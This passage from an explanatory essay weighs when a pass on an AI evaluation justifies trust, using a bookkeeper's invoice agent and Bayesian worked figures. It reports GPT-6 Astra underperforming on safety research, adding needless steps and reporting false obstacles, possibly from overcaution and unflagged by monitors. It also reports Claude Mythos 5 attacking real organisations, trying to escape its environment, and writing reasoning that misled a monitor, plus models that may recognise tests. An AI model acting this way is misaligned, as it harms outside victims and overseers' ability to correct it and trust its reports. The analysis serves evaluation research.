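- **Discrimination loss** is 78 − 66 = 12. It comes from following the agent on the wrong invoices.

A warning to rely on the agent less would address only a quarter of her problem.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve decisions because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did over-rely on it, but this worsened their decisions very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's recommendations to accept. The main estimate may exaggerate this loss, because it compares people with an ideal decision-maker fitted to the same answers,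 but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more cautious estimate.

People can also distrust good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75 per cent of trials, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. They would have done better never to override it. Random overrides would have rejected three correct recommendations for every wrong one, so a ratio of introduced to corrected errors only slightly above two would still show some skill. How the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

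### What a passed test is worth

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. A user may understand how a system really reaches its answers and find that this matches what she expects of good reasoning. Or she may rely on the system's behaviour in an evaluation, much as a patient relies on a doctor's record of correct diagnoses. An evaluation supports trust to the extent that only a system capable of keeping the contract can pass it.

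Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the bookkeeper is 80 per cent sure that an agent is sound, and sound agents pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time. If unsound agents pass it 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises her belief to

(0.80 × 0.99)/(0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.815.

She has learned almost nothing. The result depends heavily on how often unsound agents pass:

| Unsound agents that pass | Her belief after a pass | Her belief after a fail |
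|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 28.6% |
| 44% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 4.3% |

If sound agents always do good work and unsound ones never do, her belief that an agent is sound must exceed 0.9, her break-even probability. For a pass to raise her belief that far, the test must fail more than 56 per cent of unsound agents. A vendor that reports only how well sound agents score does not tell her what share of unsound agents fail.

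An easy test can still be useful when an agent fails it. Failing the easiest test in the table lowers her belief that the agent is sound from 80 to under 29 per cent, a far larger change than a pass produces. Repeating the test also helps if the results are independent, and ten passes in a row would then raise her belief to about 91 per cent. But if an unsound agent passes because it recognises the test, it will probably pass all ten, just as a sound agent would.

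Developers seldom know how often unsound systems would pass their tests. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model covertly tried to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it." For that kind of fault, unsound models may pass about as often as sound ones.

### Four further conditions

Even a test that unsound systems usually fail covers only some circumstances and one version of the machine. Whether a pass justifies relying on the machine also depends on four conditions:

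1. The machine's real work resembles the test.
2. Failure is costly to whoever controls the machine.
3. People can notice errors and reverse them.
4. The evidence is strong enough for the stakes.

Small departures from the test do little harm. Suppose the bookkeeper puts the chance of good work at 97.5 per cent for the kinds of batches tested and 50 per cent for any other kind. Her overall estimate stays above 0.9 if unfamiliar batches make up less than about 16 per cent of the work. She would do better to rely on the agent for the familiar batches and check the others, but to do this she must know which batches the test covered.

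The cost to the controller matters because a vendor decides how much to spend on reliability. Suppose a more convenient version of the agent would earn the vendor an extra $5 a batch but spoil an extra 2 per cent of batches. Each spoiled batch costs a client $400, so clients lose an average of $8 a batch. The vendor gains by releasing this version unless it has to bear more than $250 of each loss. This condition matters less for a fixed program that the vendor can't alter.

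Noticing and reversing errors reduces the loss from misplaced trust. If the bookkeeper notices half of the bad batches in time to recover $300 of the $400 lost on each, a bad batch costs the firm $250 on average. Her break-even probability falls from 0.9 to 0.84, so she could rely on the agent she had given a 0.884 chance of sound work. She would also get the feedback that many of Jones and colleagues' participants lacked.

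OpenAI had this protection when it tried out a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. It could do this because it had started with a small group of internal users.

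Higher stakes require stronger evidence. If a bad batch cost $4,000, the bookkeeper would need a probability of 0.99 that the agent is sound, and even the strictest test in the table would not be enough. Starting from 80 per cent, she would need a test that fails at least 96 per cent of unsound agents. Webb and Hunt suggest reducing the amount of trust a task requires by giving the machine less autonomy. For example, a rescue robot could search a building alone but ask a person whether to stop searching to help a civilian.

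### Covert underperformance at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about GPT-6 Astra's work for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes it at length. Researchers had noticed that the model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. One project on evaluating sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

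According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI tested its models on pairs of coding tasks, one presented as safety research and the other as research on improving AI capabilities. The two versions differed only in names, comments and documentation. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety framing and 16 per cent under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

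Refusals explain little of the difference. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed runs with an explicit refusal, and 4.7 after it also removed runs whose written reasoning contained an intention to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run that contained even brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it has not established the cause.

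The ability to notice errors was the condition that failed most clearly. In most of the sessions researchers complained about, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI could measure the gap only because it ran both versions of each task. A researcher with a single project has nothing to compare it with and may conclude that a sound idea doesn't work. Similarly, a bookkeeper can spot a wrong match by checking it, but if her agent falsely reports that a delivery note is missing, she has to ask the supplier to find out.

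The case also shows the limits of ensuring that the controller suffers when the system fails. OpenAI trained the model and its own research suffered, so it had a strong incentive to prevent the problem, but that didn't help until its staff noticed something wrong. Good results on ordinary coding would not have revealed the problem either, because describing almost the same task differently in effect created a different contract.

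### Attacks on real systems during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each, the model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target as an exercise and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

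Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that when Anthropic resampled the run, the model treated the outputs of its actions as signs of a real system only 1 per cent of the time. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context judged 79 per cent of them to be real. The model stopped attacking when Anthropic told it unambiguously that it was on the real internet.

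The main failure was that Anthropic's earlier audits, as it admits, "did not adequately model the conditions" of the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and further safeguards apply. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against trusting these models with hacking exercises than against trusting them with ordinary work such as invoices. However, Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60 per cent of simulated software tasks.

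Anthropic also took until August to find one of the attacks, which had taken place in January. The company later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when the record included the model's written reasoning, and about half when it did not. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated, so a supervisor who relied on the model's explanations would probably have missed the attack too. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but that could not undo the break-in at the security company.

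The outside organisations bore the direct harm, so the controller was harmed at most indirectly. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one trained without certain exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Such attacks may eventually do serious harm to developers too, and a lawyer quoted by SC Media warns that victims could file criminal complaints.

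Anthropic has since written tests based on the incidents, but some of them don't reliably distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. One recreated a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. A Claude model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs and passed the other 62 per cent. Many clean runs would rule out such a model. But Mythos 5 never attacked in this test, even though it had already broken into real systems elsewhere.

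Another test recreated the circumstances of the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If the models knew,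 their better behaviour is weak evidence for trusting them more.
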